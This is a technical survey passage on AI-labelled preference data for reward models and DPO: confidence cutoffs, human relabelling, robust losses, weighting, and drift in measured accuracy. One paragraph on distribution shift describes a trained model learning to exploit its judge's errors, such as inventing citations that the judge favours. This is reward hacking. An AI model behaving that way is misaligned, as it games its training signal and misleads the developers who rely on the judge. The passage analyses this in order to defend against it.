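A single confidence cutoff for the whole pool keeps a larger share of pairs from topics where the judge is confident. These topics probably have checkable answers, as the frontier judges' lower error rate on RewardBench suggests. The cutoff would remove more of the pairs about advice, creative writing and sensitive subjects, and more of those from users who write in languages the judge handles less well or whose tastes differ from the majority's. Simulated Annotators, by design, removes more pairs that reflect minority tastes. No published study appears to have measured which topics or users a confidence cutoff removes from preference data.

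The example pool shows how large the shift could be. Suppose half its pairs are factual and half are open-ended, and each confidence band has the same accuracy for both topics:

| Confidence band | Accuracy | Factual pairs | Open-ended pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 96% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| High | 88% | 21,000 | 9,000 |
| Middle | 75% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Low | 60% | 12,000 | 28,000 |

The cutoff for 90% precision keeps 30,000 factual pairs and 10,000 open-ended ones, so the open-ended share falls from 50% to 25%. Overall precision doesn't reveal this shift because precision is close to 90% for both topics.

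### Stratified cutoffs

A stratified cutoff is a separate cutoff for each topic or group of users. The developer can use it to equalise either accuracy or coverage, and the two have opposite effects on the mix:

| Rule | Factual pairs kept (precision) | Open-ended pairs kept (precision) | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 30,000 (90.4%) | 10,000 (88.8%) | 90% |
| 90% target for each topic | 30,800 (90%) | 4,000 (90%) | 90% |
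| Top 40% of each topic | 20,000 (91.6%) | 20,000 (81.9%) | 86.8% |
| Top 24.7% of each topic | 12,350 (93.8%) | 12,350 (86.2%) | 90% |

Giving each topic the same accuracy target makes the imbalance worse here, because accurate factual pairs can no longer offset errors in the open-ended ones. Equal coverage, which keeps the same share of pairs from each topic, restores the mix. It either lowers precision by about three points or, if the 90% target stays, reduces the number of kept pairs by 38%. Lin and colleagues used equal coverage to keep the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant at every level of filtering.

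Equal coverage does not ensure that the model gets the most useful pairs. DOTA groups similar questions and favours groups with a high average PFP, with a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled. On Llama-3-8B, this method scored 42.8 on the objective tasks. Sampling the same number of questions from every group scored 39.7, barely above random selection. Always taking the group with the highest PFP scored 40.9.

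The two kinds of stratified cutoff also differ in how many calibration labels they need. In the example, 200 of the 500 labelled calibration pairs fall above the single cutoff. With a 90% target for each topic, getting 200 pairs above each cutoff takes about 325 labels for factual pairs and 2,500 for open-ended ones, because only 8% of open-ended pairs survive. If the guarantees must all hold at once, the developer must also divide δ among the topics. With the exact bound and δ = 0.1, this lowers the number of errors allowed in 200 accepted pairs from 14 to 12 for two topics and to 10 for ten topics.

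Equal coverage needs no extra calibration labels. The developer replaces each pair's confidence with its percentile within its topic and runs the usual search on a single calibration set. The guarantee then covers only overall precision, so precision on a single topic may fall well below the target, as it does for the open-ended pairs in the table.

When prompts are plentiful, labelling more pairs from the topic that filtering thinned out avoids most of this trade-off. In the example, labelling another 100,000 similar open-ended pairs would bring the number kept under the original cutoff to 30,000, the same as for factual pairs, with an overall precision of 89.6%.

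## What to do with the pairs below the cutoff

Instead of discarding the pairs below the cutoff, a developer can have people or a more trusted model relabel them, or train on them with less weight. Both methods recover correct labels that a filter would lose. In the example pool, the cutoff for 85% precision discards 40,000 pairs, of which 24,000 have correct labels. If people relabelled all 40,000 without mistakes, the developer could train on the whole pool at 91% precision. Weighting takes little human time, unlike relabelling, but it helps only if the weights match the labels' actual accuracy.

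### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Human labels add most where the judge is least accurate. By the formula for $V$, 6,000 correct human labels in the low band raise the value of the best kept set from 29,400 clean pairs to about 34,900. The same number spread randomly over the pool raises it to about 33,100. Labelling the low band instead of random pairs therefore increases the gain by about half. Larger gains require a model that learns from the corrections and applies what it learns to other pairs.

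Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built such a system at Microsoft. It works in rounds on a random quarter of the dataset:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the researchers sort them by reward gap. The sorted curve has two sharp bends.
3. Pairs above the upper bend keep their labels. If a gap is as far below zero as the upper bend is above it, the system flips the label automatically.
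4. People label the next pairs up, where the reward model contradicts the label less strongly or finds little difference.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more trusted AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

The final reward model relabels the entire dataset for DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF dialogues | TL;DR summaries |
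|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used human labels for 6% of the dialogues and 7% of the summaries, yet it beat full human annotation by about two points. The comparison somewhat favours RLTHF because its reward model relabelled every pair, which can average out annotators' mistakes, while the all-human model trained on the original labels. Relabelling the all-human dataset the same way would have been a fairer test.

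On separate dialogue pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. Correcting 6% of the labels can directly raise the dataset's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, so most of this gain came from applying the corrections to similar pairs. On summaries, accuracy reached 88.0%, well above the 73–77% agreement between annotators. The reference labels were therefore probably cleaner than ordinary annotations, and results with ordinary annotators may be worse.

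In a smaller test, accuracy on dialogues was near 75% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels alone barely helped, because the much more numerous AI labels outweighed the corrections. Accuracy reached 87.7% when the researchers also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many of the doubtful AI labels.

The system can also miss consistent errors by the judge. Its first reward model learns from the judge's labels, so if the judge consistently favours long answers, the pairs it mislabels can receive large reward gaps and never reach a person. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the most confident pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to detect only a serious misunderstanding of the task. A developer who suspects a consistent bias should also have people label some randomly chosen confident pairs.

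### Curating millions of pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a small amount of careful human work to clean 40 million public preference pairs. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled one part and language models labelled the rest. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. They took all eight if the reward model was wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer. The language models labelled these pairs using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times.

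The second stage used no further human labels. The researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model only on the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. This left 26 million pairs.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while curated pairs kept improving it. In tests of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone.

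The quality of the human work also mattered. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidance for each pair. A quick human glance at a hard pair may therefore help little more than another AI label.

Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental 8-billion-parameter model on the curated pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped. Its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In Yeh and Li's experiments, removing pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels, but Liu and colleagues had used several models, guided by human labels, to check theirs.

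### An error limit for the whole dataset

A developer who relabels doubtful pairs can set an error limit for the finished dataset instead of for the AI labels alone. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, do this with two cutoffs on an uncertainty score $U$:

$$\text{label source} = \begin{cases}\text{fast model} & U \le u_1\\ \text{reasoning model} & u_1 < U \le u_2\\ \text{person} & U > u_2\end{cases}$$

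For each pair of cutoffs, the method uses a calibration set to compute an upper bound on the dataset's error rate, treating human labels as correct. It then selects the cheapest pair whose bound is below the limit α. As in Cascaded Selective Evaluation, doubtful cases go to a stronger labeller, but here the final labeller is a person.

A limit on the error rate of the whole dataset allows more AI labels than the same limit on the AI labels alone. In the example pool, the top three bands contain 60,000 labels, of which 9,000 are wrong. With a 10% limit on the whole dataset, the developer could accept all 60,000 plus 2,500 from the low band, and people would label the other 37,500 pairs. A 10% limit on the AI labels alone would allow only 40,000. These figures leave out the safety margin for a finite calibration set.

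The researchers tested HyPAC on question answering, logic, mathematics and code, not preference pairs. With a 5% error limit, it made annotating MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 78.5% cheaper than using only people, with an average error rate of 4.0%. Combining people with only one of the two models saved at most 70.9%. The savings depend on the study's assumption that each human label costs as much as 32,768 generated tokens.

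The guarantee is weaker in practice than the theorem suggests. The error rate should stay within the 5% limit in 95% of runs, but on logic puzzles it averaged 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of runs exceeded the limit. Small test sets account for some of this, and searching over many pairs of cutoffs may also contribute, as it does with single cutoffs. A developer who needs a firm guarantee can use fixed-sequence testing for pairs too.

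### Separating uncertainty from ambiguity

A reward model's prediction may be uncertain because the model has not learned enough or because the responses are equally good. A trusted label helps in the first case but adds little in the second. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to distinguish the two cases. If one model gives response 1 a 95% chance of being better and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%, but both predictions are confident and one must be wrong. If both models give 50%, the pair looks ambiguous.

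AERO works while the language model is training. The model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. The method measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

$$\text{VE}(x) = -\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. For each batch, an algorithm finds the cutoff that best separates high scores from low ones. Prompts above the cutoff go to a trusted labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest.

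Before choosing a pair, the method excludes those on which the reward models' individual predictions have an average entropy above 0.6. A single model's entropy exceeds 0.6 when it gives each response a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. For prompts that go to the trusted labeller, the method picks a pair on which the reward models' predictions differ strongly. For the rest, it picks the pair on which the ensemble is most confident. The method uses the ensemble's labels to train only the language model, so the reward models are not trained on their own mistakes.

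The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of trusted labels. SEA is an earlier method that also mixes trusted labels with labels from an ensemble, but does not choose prompts by disagreement.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
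| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with 30–40% fewer trusted labels. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right prompts. Randomly choosing the same share of prompts for the labeller gave lower win rates at every budget. Excluding ambiguous pairs gave only a small advantage late in training. Also sending low-confidence pairs to the trusted labeller used about 38,000 labels on the smallest model and made the results slightly worse.

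The trusted labeller was a reward model, which labels a given pair the same way every time. Human labels on ambiguous pairs vary, so excluding those pairs might help more when the trusted labeller is a person. Singhal and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Weighting each pair by its accuracy

A hard cutoff gives every pair above it a weight of 1 and every pair below it a weight of 0. Intermediate weights make better use of the same labels if the developer knows how accurate each band is. If band $i$ has $n_i$ pairs with accuracy $q_i$ and weight $w_i$, the formula for $V$ becomes

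$$V = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i n_i(2q_i-1)\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 n_i}$$

This is largest when each weight is proportional to $2q_i-1$, and the value is then $\sum_i n_i(2q_i-1)^2$. For the example pool:

| Band | Accuracy | Weight | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 96% | 0.92 | 8,464 |
| High | 88% | 0.76 | 17,328 |
| Middle | 75% | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| Low | 60% | 0.20 | 1,600 |
| All | 75% | – | 32,392 |

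The best hard cutoff gives a value of 29,400, so weighting adds about 10%. The 40,000 pairs in the low band contribute only 1,600 of the weighted total. A developer with limited compute can discard them and weight the other three bands, which gives 30,792.

The weights have to come from measured accuracy. Weights based on the confidences of the overconfident judge described earlier lower the value to about 28,300, which is less than the hard cutoff gives. A calibration set of 500 pairs is large enough to avoid this. About 200 of those pairs fall in the low band, so the standard error of that band's accuracy is about 3.5 points, and an overestimate of that size lowers the value only to about 32,200.

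### Soft labels

Soft labels extend weighting to individual pairs, using the judge's probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner is better. One way to use that probability is to make it the target of the cross-entropy loss, as described earlier for reward models. For a pair with $\hat p = 0.5$, training then pushes the gap between the two responses' scores to zero, even if there was good reason for the model to score one higher.

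*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the gap $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,\Delta\big)$$

The factor $2\hat p-1$ also scales the gradient, so a pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no effect on training, while one with $\hat p = 0.95$ has nearly its full effect. In the experiments, PaLM 2 Large supplied the probabilities and compared the trained models' answers with its own. These were the trained models' win rates:

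| Loss | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Everyday plans | Plans, mostly moderate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 16.9% | 86.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Soft target | 17.2% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Scaled gap | 19.3% | 88.9% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

The soft target did worst where the judge was often only moderately confident, even though it produced the best model of the three at predicting which response the judge preferred. The researchers attribute this to a loss that reproduces the judge's preferences accurately but does not push the model hard enough towards the better answers.

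Scaling the gap helped throughout the experiments, but the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so they do not show that scaling protects against wrong labels. Scaling would do little if the labelling model were overconfident. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave one group of pairs an average probability of 0.98, but its measured accuracy on them was 61%. The scaled loss would multiply the gaps for these pairs by 0.96, when that accuracy justifies only 0.22.

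### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who has no useful confidence score can adjust the loss for the overall error rate. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, which applies label smoothing: it treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the expected effect of the flips. With $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the ordinary loss, the two formulas are

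$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\Delta$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(\Delta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

As the right-hand sides show, cDPO penalises large gaps, while rDPO rewards them. Random flips already shrink the gaps a model learns, and cDPO shrinks them further. If everyone prefers the same response but 20% of labels are flipped, plain DPO learns a gap of 1.39 and cDPO one of 0.75. rDPO's loss, averaged over the flips, equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so with enough data it learns the gap it would learn from clean labels.

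That average is reliable only if the model sees many comparable pairs. On a single pair, rDPO's loss falls without limit as the gap grows, even if the label is wrong. A large model can treat most pairs separately, so it may widen the gaps on wrong labels too. The extra push also grows quickly with the assumed error rate, from 0.33 at ε = 0.2 to 2 at ε = 0.4, so an overestimate can be quite harmful.

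In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The task was easy because the model only had to write positive reviews and the researchers had removed close pairs.

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss for developers who know only an upper limit on the error rate. For an assumed rate $\hat\varepsilon$, it is

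$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}$$

Unlike the ordinary loss, this one gives little weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, many of which are wrong, and the most weight to pairs whose responses the model finds hard to separate. The researchers prove that overestimating the error rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that everyone prefers the same response. If 80% of people prefer response 1 and no labels are wrong, an assumed error rate of 20% makes the loss treat the preference as unanimous, so the method can erase real minority views.

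Wang and colleagues also compared the reward-model versions of these losses on UltraFeedback's AI labels, without adding any flips. They again measured win rates against the starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Loss | DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, Qwen-3-8B | Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.4% | 56.3% | 68.9% | 54.3% |
| Label smoothing | 63.1% | 55.1% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
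| Noise-corrected (as in rDPO) | 72.1% | 58.3% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 74.3% | 60.6% | 72.5% | 64.6% |

Label smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss in all four cases. The noise-corrected loss raised the Qwen reward model's win rate by almost 10 points but lowered the Llama reward model's by 5. Wang and colleagues' loss did best in all four cases, but not under heavier noise. When 40% of the labels in a set of summaries were flipped, it gave Llama-3.2-3B a win rate of 77.2%, compared with 82.9% for a robust loss from Wu, Xie and colleagues. The researchers tuned every method's settings, and a developer would need a trusted way to compare models to do the same.

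### Learning the weights during training

Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight the pairs, so they don't have to choose an error rate. For each pair, the network receives the sum and the difference of the two responses' DPO scores. They train it so that the language model's preference stays the same when they translate the prompt into Chinese and back. This requires no trusted labels, but it can miss a consistent bias, because a model that favours long answers will probably still favour them after the prompt is reworded.

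The method depends on the network distinguishing correct labels from flipped ones, which became harder as noise increased. With 20% of labels flipped in the summary data, correct labels received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. With 40% flipped in the dialogue data, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights were nearly useless. In that condition, the win rate over plain DPO was 40.6% for the learned weights and 41.4% for rDPO, with ties counted separately. On summaries at the same flip rate, it was 61.1% for the learned weights and 52.4% for rDPO. cDPO lost to plain DPO more often than it won in all six conditions.

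A simpler rule, which weights each pair by the model's current probability that its label is right, did about as well as the trained network in some conditions. With 30% of the summary labels flipped, it won 61.5% of comparisons, against 61.1% for the network. With 40% flipped, it won only 49.4%.

### What each option needs

| Option | Human time | Error rate | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
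| Hard cutoff | Calibration set | Chosen limit | Good ranking |
| Relabelling by people | Calibration set if there is an error limit, plus the doubtful pairs | Optional limit | Good ranking |
| Weighting by band | Calibration set | Measured for each band | Good ranking |
| Soft labels | None | Not needed | Well calibrated for each pair |
| cDPO or rDPO | None | One accurate estimate | Not needed |
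| Wang and colleagues' loss | None | Upper limit | Not needed |
| Learned weights | None | Not needed | Not needed |

A developer who already has a calibration set can use band weights instead of a hard cutoff without labelling more pairs. If there is no calibration set, Wang and colleagues' loss has the best results on AI-labelled data, and there is little reason to use cDPO. But no loss that depends only on an error rate can correct a judge's consistent bias. Correcting it requires labels from people or from a judge that does not share the bias.

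Relabelling and weighting also work together. If people correctly label 6,000 low-band pairs in the example pool and the developer weights the rest by band, the pool is worth about 38,200 clean pairs, 30% more than with the best hard cutoff.

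## When the measured accuracy does not hold

A cutoff certified at 90% precision guarantees that level only on average, across pairs like those in the calibration set. Precision can fall well below the target when the prompts or the trained model change, and it may be below the target for some kinds of prompt even before any change. The measured precision also depends on reference labels that may be unstable.

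### Exchangeability and how training breaks it

The guarantees described earlier assume exchangeability, or the slightly stronger condition that all pairs are independent draws from one source. Calibration pairs and training pairs are exchangeable if every ordering of the combined set is equally likely, so that nothing about a pair shows which group it came from. A developer with a finished pool can ensure exchangeability by drawing the calibration set at random from that pool. The assumption fails when the developer reuses the cutoff on pairs from a later batch or another source.

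New prompts can lower precision even if the judge is as accurate as before on every kind of prompt. Suppose a cutoff keeps 60% of factual pairs, with 95% precision, and 15% of open-ended pairs, with 70% precision. The calibration set came from a pool with equal numbers of both, but the next batch is 80% open-ended. For 10,000 pairs of each mix:

| Mix | Factual pairs kept (correct) | Open-ended pairs kept (correct) | Precision |
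|---|---|---|---|
| Half open-ended | 3,000 (2,850) | 750 (525) | 90% |
| 80% open-ended | 1,200 (1,140) | 1,200 (840) | 82.5% |

Kotte applied cutoffs to new datasets on which the model's overall error rate exceeded the limit. On tasks other than preference labelling, a fixed cutoff missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

In online training, the model being trained writes the responses, so the pairs change even if the prompts don't. As the model improves, obvious failures become rarer and more pairs are close in quality, which makes judges' errors more common. If the developer also uses the current model as the judge, each update changes the confidence score too. Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Conformal Selective Acting* that a test calibrated on an earlier score describes a different distribution from that of later rounds, so its guarantee does not carry over.

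The most damaging change occurs when the model being trained learns to produce responses that exploit the judge's errors. Suppose the judge prefers answers with invented citations and assigns high confidence to those labels, and that these mistakes make up 1% of the kept pairs at calibration. The other kept labels are 90.9% correct, so overall precision is 90%. Training rewards invented citations, so they become more common until these mistakes make up 20% of the kept pairs. Precision is then 0.8 × 90.9%, or about 73%. A stricter cutoff would not help, because the judge assigns these wrong labels high confidence.

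### Recalibrating, reweighting and monitoring

The most dependable remedy is to label a new random sample from each batch and search for the cutoff again, but each search can miss the target. If each of ten searches independently has a 10% chance of missing, the chance that at least one misses is 65%. Dividing δ by ten limits that chance to 10%, with the same tradeoff as dividing it among ten topics.

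Reweighting reuses the old calibration labels. It weights each calibration pair by its type's share of the new batch divided by that type's share of the old one. In the table, factual pairs get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and open-ended pairs get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted precision is 82.5%, so the cutoff has to be stricter.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Of 1,000 calibration pairs, 375 would lie above the cutoff, but after weighting they would be about as informative as 240 equally weighted pairs. The exact bound also doesn't apply to weighted counts. A developer who needs that bound can keep all 75 open-ended pairs above the cutoff and a random quarter of the 300 factual ones, which leaves 150 pairs in the new proportions.

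Reweighting assumes that the judge's accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same and that the calibration set contains enough pairs of every kind. The invented citations violate the second assumption, because only about two of 200 accepted calibration pairs would involve them, and the weighted estimate would depend almost entirely on those two. According to Khosravi and Huo, reweighting methods of this type also give a bound that is valid at any single time but not at all times simultaneously, so a developer who checks repeatedly during training can't assume that the bound holds at every check.

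Khosravi and Huo designed a test that allows continuous checking. Their example is a hospital whose medical model keeps learning while a rule-based verifier checks its answers. Each cutoff has an imaginary stake, which is bet on the error rate being below the limit. With a 10% limit and a bet of 0.5, each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the true error rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is then at most 10%, however often the developer checks the results. A stake that reaches that level is therefore good evidence that the cutoff is safe. Testing several cutoffs at once requires a higher level.

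Past winnings can hide a recent drop in accuracy, so one version of the method resets the stakes at set intervals. The formal guarantee allows some excess error, which shrinks as accepted answers accumulate and grows with drift between resets. In tests that included five live runs with model updates, this version was the only one of ten methods that met its guarantee and kept releasing answers in every condition. But the test needs a verdict on every released answer, which a rule-based verifier can supply cheaply. For preference pairs, a developer would have to buy trusted labels for a random sample of the kept pairs in each batch.

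### When a guarantee is impossible or empty

Any test needs many labels to certify a cutoff whose true error rate is close to the limit. Khosravi and Huo prove that the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)/\eta^2$, where η is the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples this lower bound. In the betting example, certifying a cutoff takes about 140 labels if its true error rate is 5%. At 8%, it takes about 970, even with the best choice of bet.

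A guarantee can also hold because the filter keeps no pairs. Kotte proves that if the overall error rate exceeds the limit and the confidence score carries no information about correctness, the only valid rule is to keep nothing. Keeping nothing is common under strict limits. In tests, the most sensitive of three bounds certified a cutoff in 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit.

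Other guarantees limit a less useful error rate. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the cutoff after each checked answer, and in Kotte's tests it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. But it counts withheld answers as error-free, so it limits errors as a share of all answers, not of kept ones. A filter that kept 20% of pairs, half of them mislabelled, would meet a 10% limit.

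After abrupt changes of dataset, adaptive inference missed the target on as many transfers as a fixed cutoff did, at all seven step sizes tested. Kotte attributes this to the method learning only from the answers it releases. A monitor that saw the outcome of every answer certified none of the 16 transfers, which was correct, and it still released 65–97% of answers on data where the target was achievable. The printed formula for adaptive inference loosens the cutoff after an error, when it should tighten it. If the experiments used that formula, they understate what the method can do.

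### Weak groups behind a good average

In the table above, precision on open-ended pairs was 70% even before the mix changed. The cutoff still met its 90% target because factual pairs made up four fifths of the kept set. Badshah and colleagues' theorem for SCOPE has the same limitation, since it bounds the error rate over all accepted pairs together but does not restrict how those errors are divided among groups.

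The groups differ more in training value than in precision. By the formula for $V$, a kept open-ended pair is worth 0.16 clean pairs and a kept factual one 0.81. A developer who looked only at the overall precision would value both at 0.64, and might think the model had enough open-ended data when that data was worth a quarter of what they expected.

Measuring precision within a group requires enough calibration pairs from that group. With 75 open-ended pairs above the cutoff, a measured precision of 70% has a standard error of about five points, so the problem would be obvious. A group making up 2% of the same 375 accepted pairs would have only seven or eight, and a precision of 70% could easily go unnoticed. Developers should therefore name the groups that matter before drawing the calibration set and sample extra pairs from the small ones. Pairs from the oversampled groups then need lower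 weights in the overall estimate.

### Errors that lean in one direction

Precision also does not measure which response the errors favour. Suppose each of 1,000 kept pairs sets a long answer against a short one, people prefer the long answer in half of them, and the judge mislabels 100 pairs, so precision is 90%. If the errors split evenly, the labels favour the long answer 500 times and length earns no bonus. If all 100 errors favour the long answer, the labels favour it 600 times, which is enough to produce the length bonus described earlier.

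The calibration set can reveal, without new labels, whether the AI labeller's errors favour a feature such as length. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs and the labeller makes 20 errors at random, the chance that at least 15 of them favour longer answers, or at least 15 favour shorter ones, is about 4%. A split that uneven is a reason to look for a bias, but a developer who checks many features will find some uneven splits by chance.

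Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a small number of human comparisons to correct biases across several judges. They first separate each judge's position bias from its preferences. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are a judge's scores for two items, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks item $i$, $b$ is the judge's bias towards whatever comes first, and $a$ is 1 if item $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. Suppose the score difference is 1 and $b$ is 2. The judge picks item $i$ with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. The average is 0.61, but without the bias the probability would be 0.73. Averaging over both orders, as BPE does, therefore understates the preference. If $b$ is the same for every pair, this doesn't change how one judge's labels rank, so it matters for soft labels and for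 combining judges more than for a cutoff.

The next step assumes that human preferences are a combination of the judges' shared opinion and the main ways in which they differ. Human labels then only have to determine $d$ numbers instead of a separate score for each of $N$ items. With $n$ human comparisons, the expected excess loss is approximately

$$\frac{N-1}{2n}\ \text{ from human labels alone}, \qquad \Delta + \frac{d}{2n}\ \text{ with the judges' help}$$

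Here Δ is the loss that remains because no combination of the judges' opinions matches people exactly. For 21 items, $d$ = 1 and Δ = 0.02, adding the judges' opinions to 100 human comparisons reduces the loss from 0.10 to 0.025. With 1,000 human comparisons, the loss is lower without the judges (0.010) than with them (about 0.021). DIAL therefore adjusts the weight of the judges' opinions according to how well the fitted model predicts human comparisons left out of the fit.

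Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on three benchmarks with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, and found that it needed few human labels to produce rankings close to people's. The method requires items that recur across many comparisons, such as the models on a leaderboard. Most responses in a training pool appear in only one pair, so a developer could use DIAL to detect and measure a judge's biases but not to correct individual labels directly.

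### Unstable reference labels

All these checks treat the reference label as correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many human labels do not record a preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some people had no opinion and answered anyway. In other studies, people formed a view on the spot and changed it when the wording changed. Annotators may also interpret a word such as "helpful" differently.

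Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in two datasets of human judgments about AI, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A judge that matched the filtered majority on every prompt would therefore be 81.4% accurate against the original majority.

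Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so part of the 18.6% may be chance. But the researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, which a larger panel cannot correct. If six annotators with stable views split 4–2 for "harmless" and four inconsistent ones all answer "harmful", the panel votes 6–4 for "harmful", and recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change the result.

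There is still a good case for majority labels. If errors are independent, five annotators who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better, as it is in many preference pairs. They also accept that some inconsistency is informative, since a person who picks response 1 in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

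Filtering out inconsistent annotators does not ensure that the remaining labels are valid, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a consistency test while judging the wrong thing. It may also exclude people who find a question difficult for good reasons. Majority labels are therefore a sound standard for factual errors and clear differences in quality, but a weak one for contested judgments about harm. For those judgments, a developer can compute precision with and without the inconsistent annotators to see whether excluding them changes the cutoff.

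Asking annotators to label some pairs twice, weeks apart, gives a rough upper limit on measurable accuracy. If each answer matches the person's stable view with probability $a$, independently each time, the two answers agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. Agreement of 80% implies that $a$ is about 0.89, so measured accuracy cannot reach 90% if the reference labels are single annotations.

### Judges close to chance

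On some tasks, a judge can identify the better response in so few pairs that no confidence cutoff gives both high precision and useful recall. Suppose a judge is always right on 20% of pairs and right half the time on the rest, for an accuracy of 60%. Even if its confidence score ranks every pair in the first group above the rest, a 90% precision target leaves room for only another 5% of the pool from the second group. Coverage is then 25% and recall is 37.5%. If the score doesn't fully separate the two groups, both figures are lower.

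Judging research proposals appears to be such a task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 proposal pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points. The estimated agreement between researchers on these pairs was 77%.

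The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, give or take about ten points. Baig and colleagues describe this as narrowly above chance, and no other model was clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general agent benchmarks. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one addressed it.

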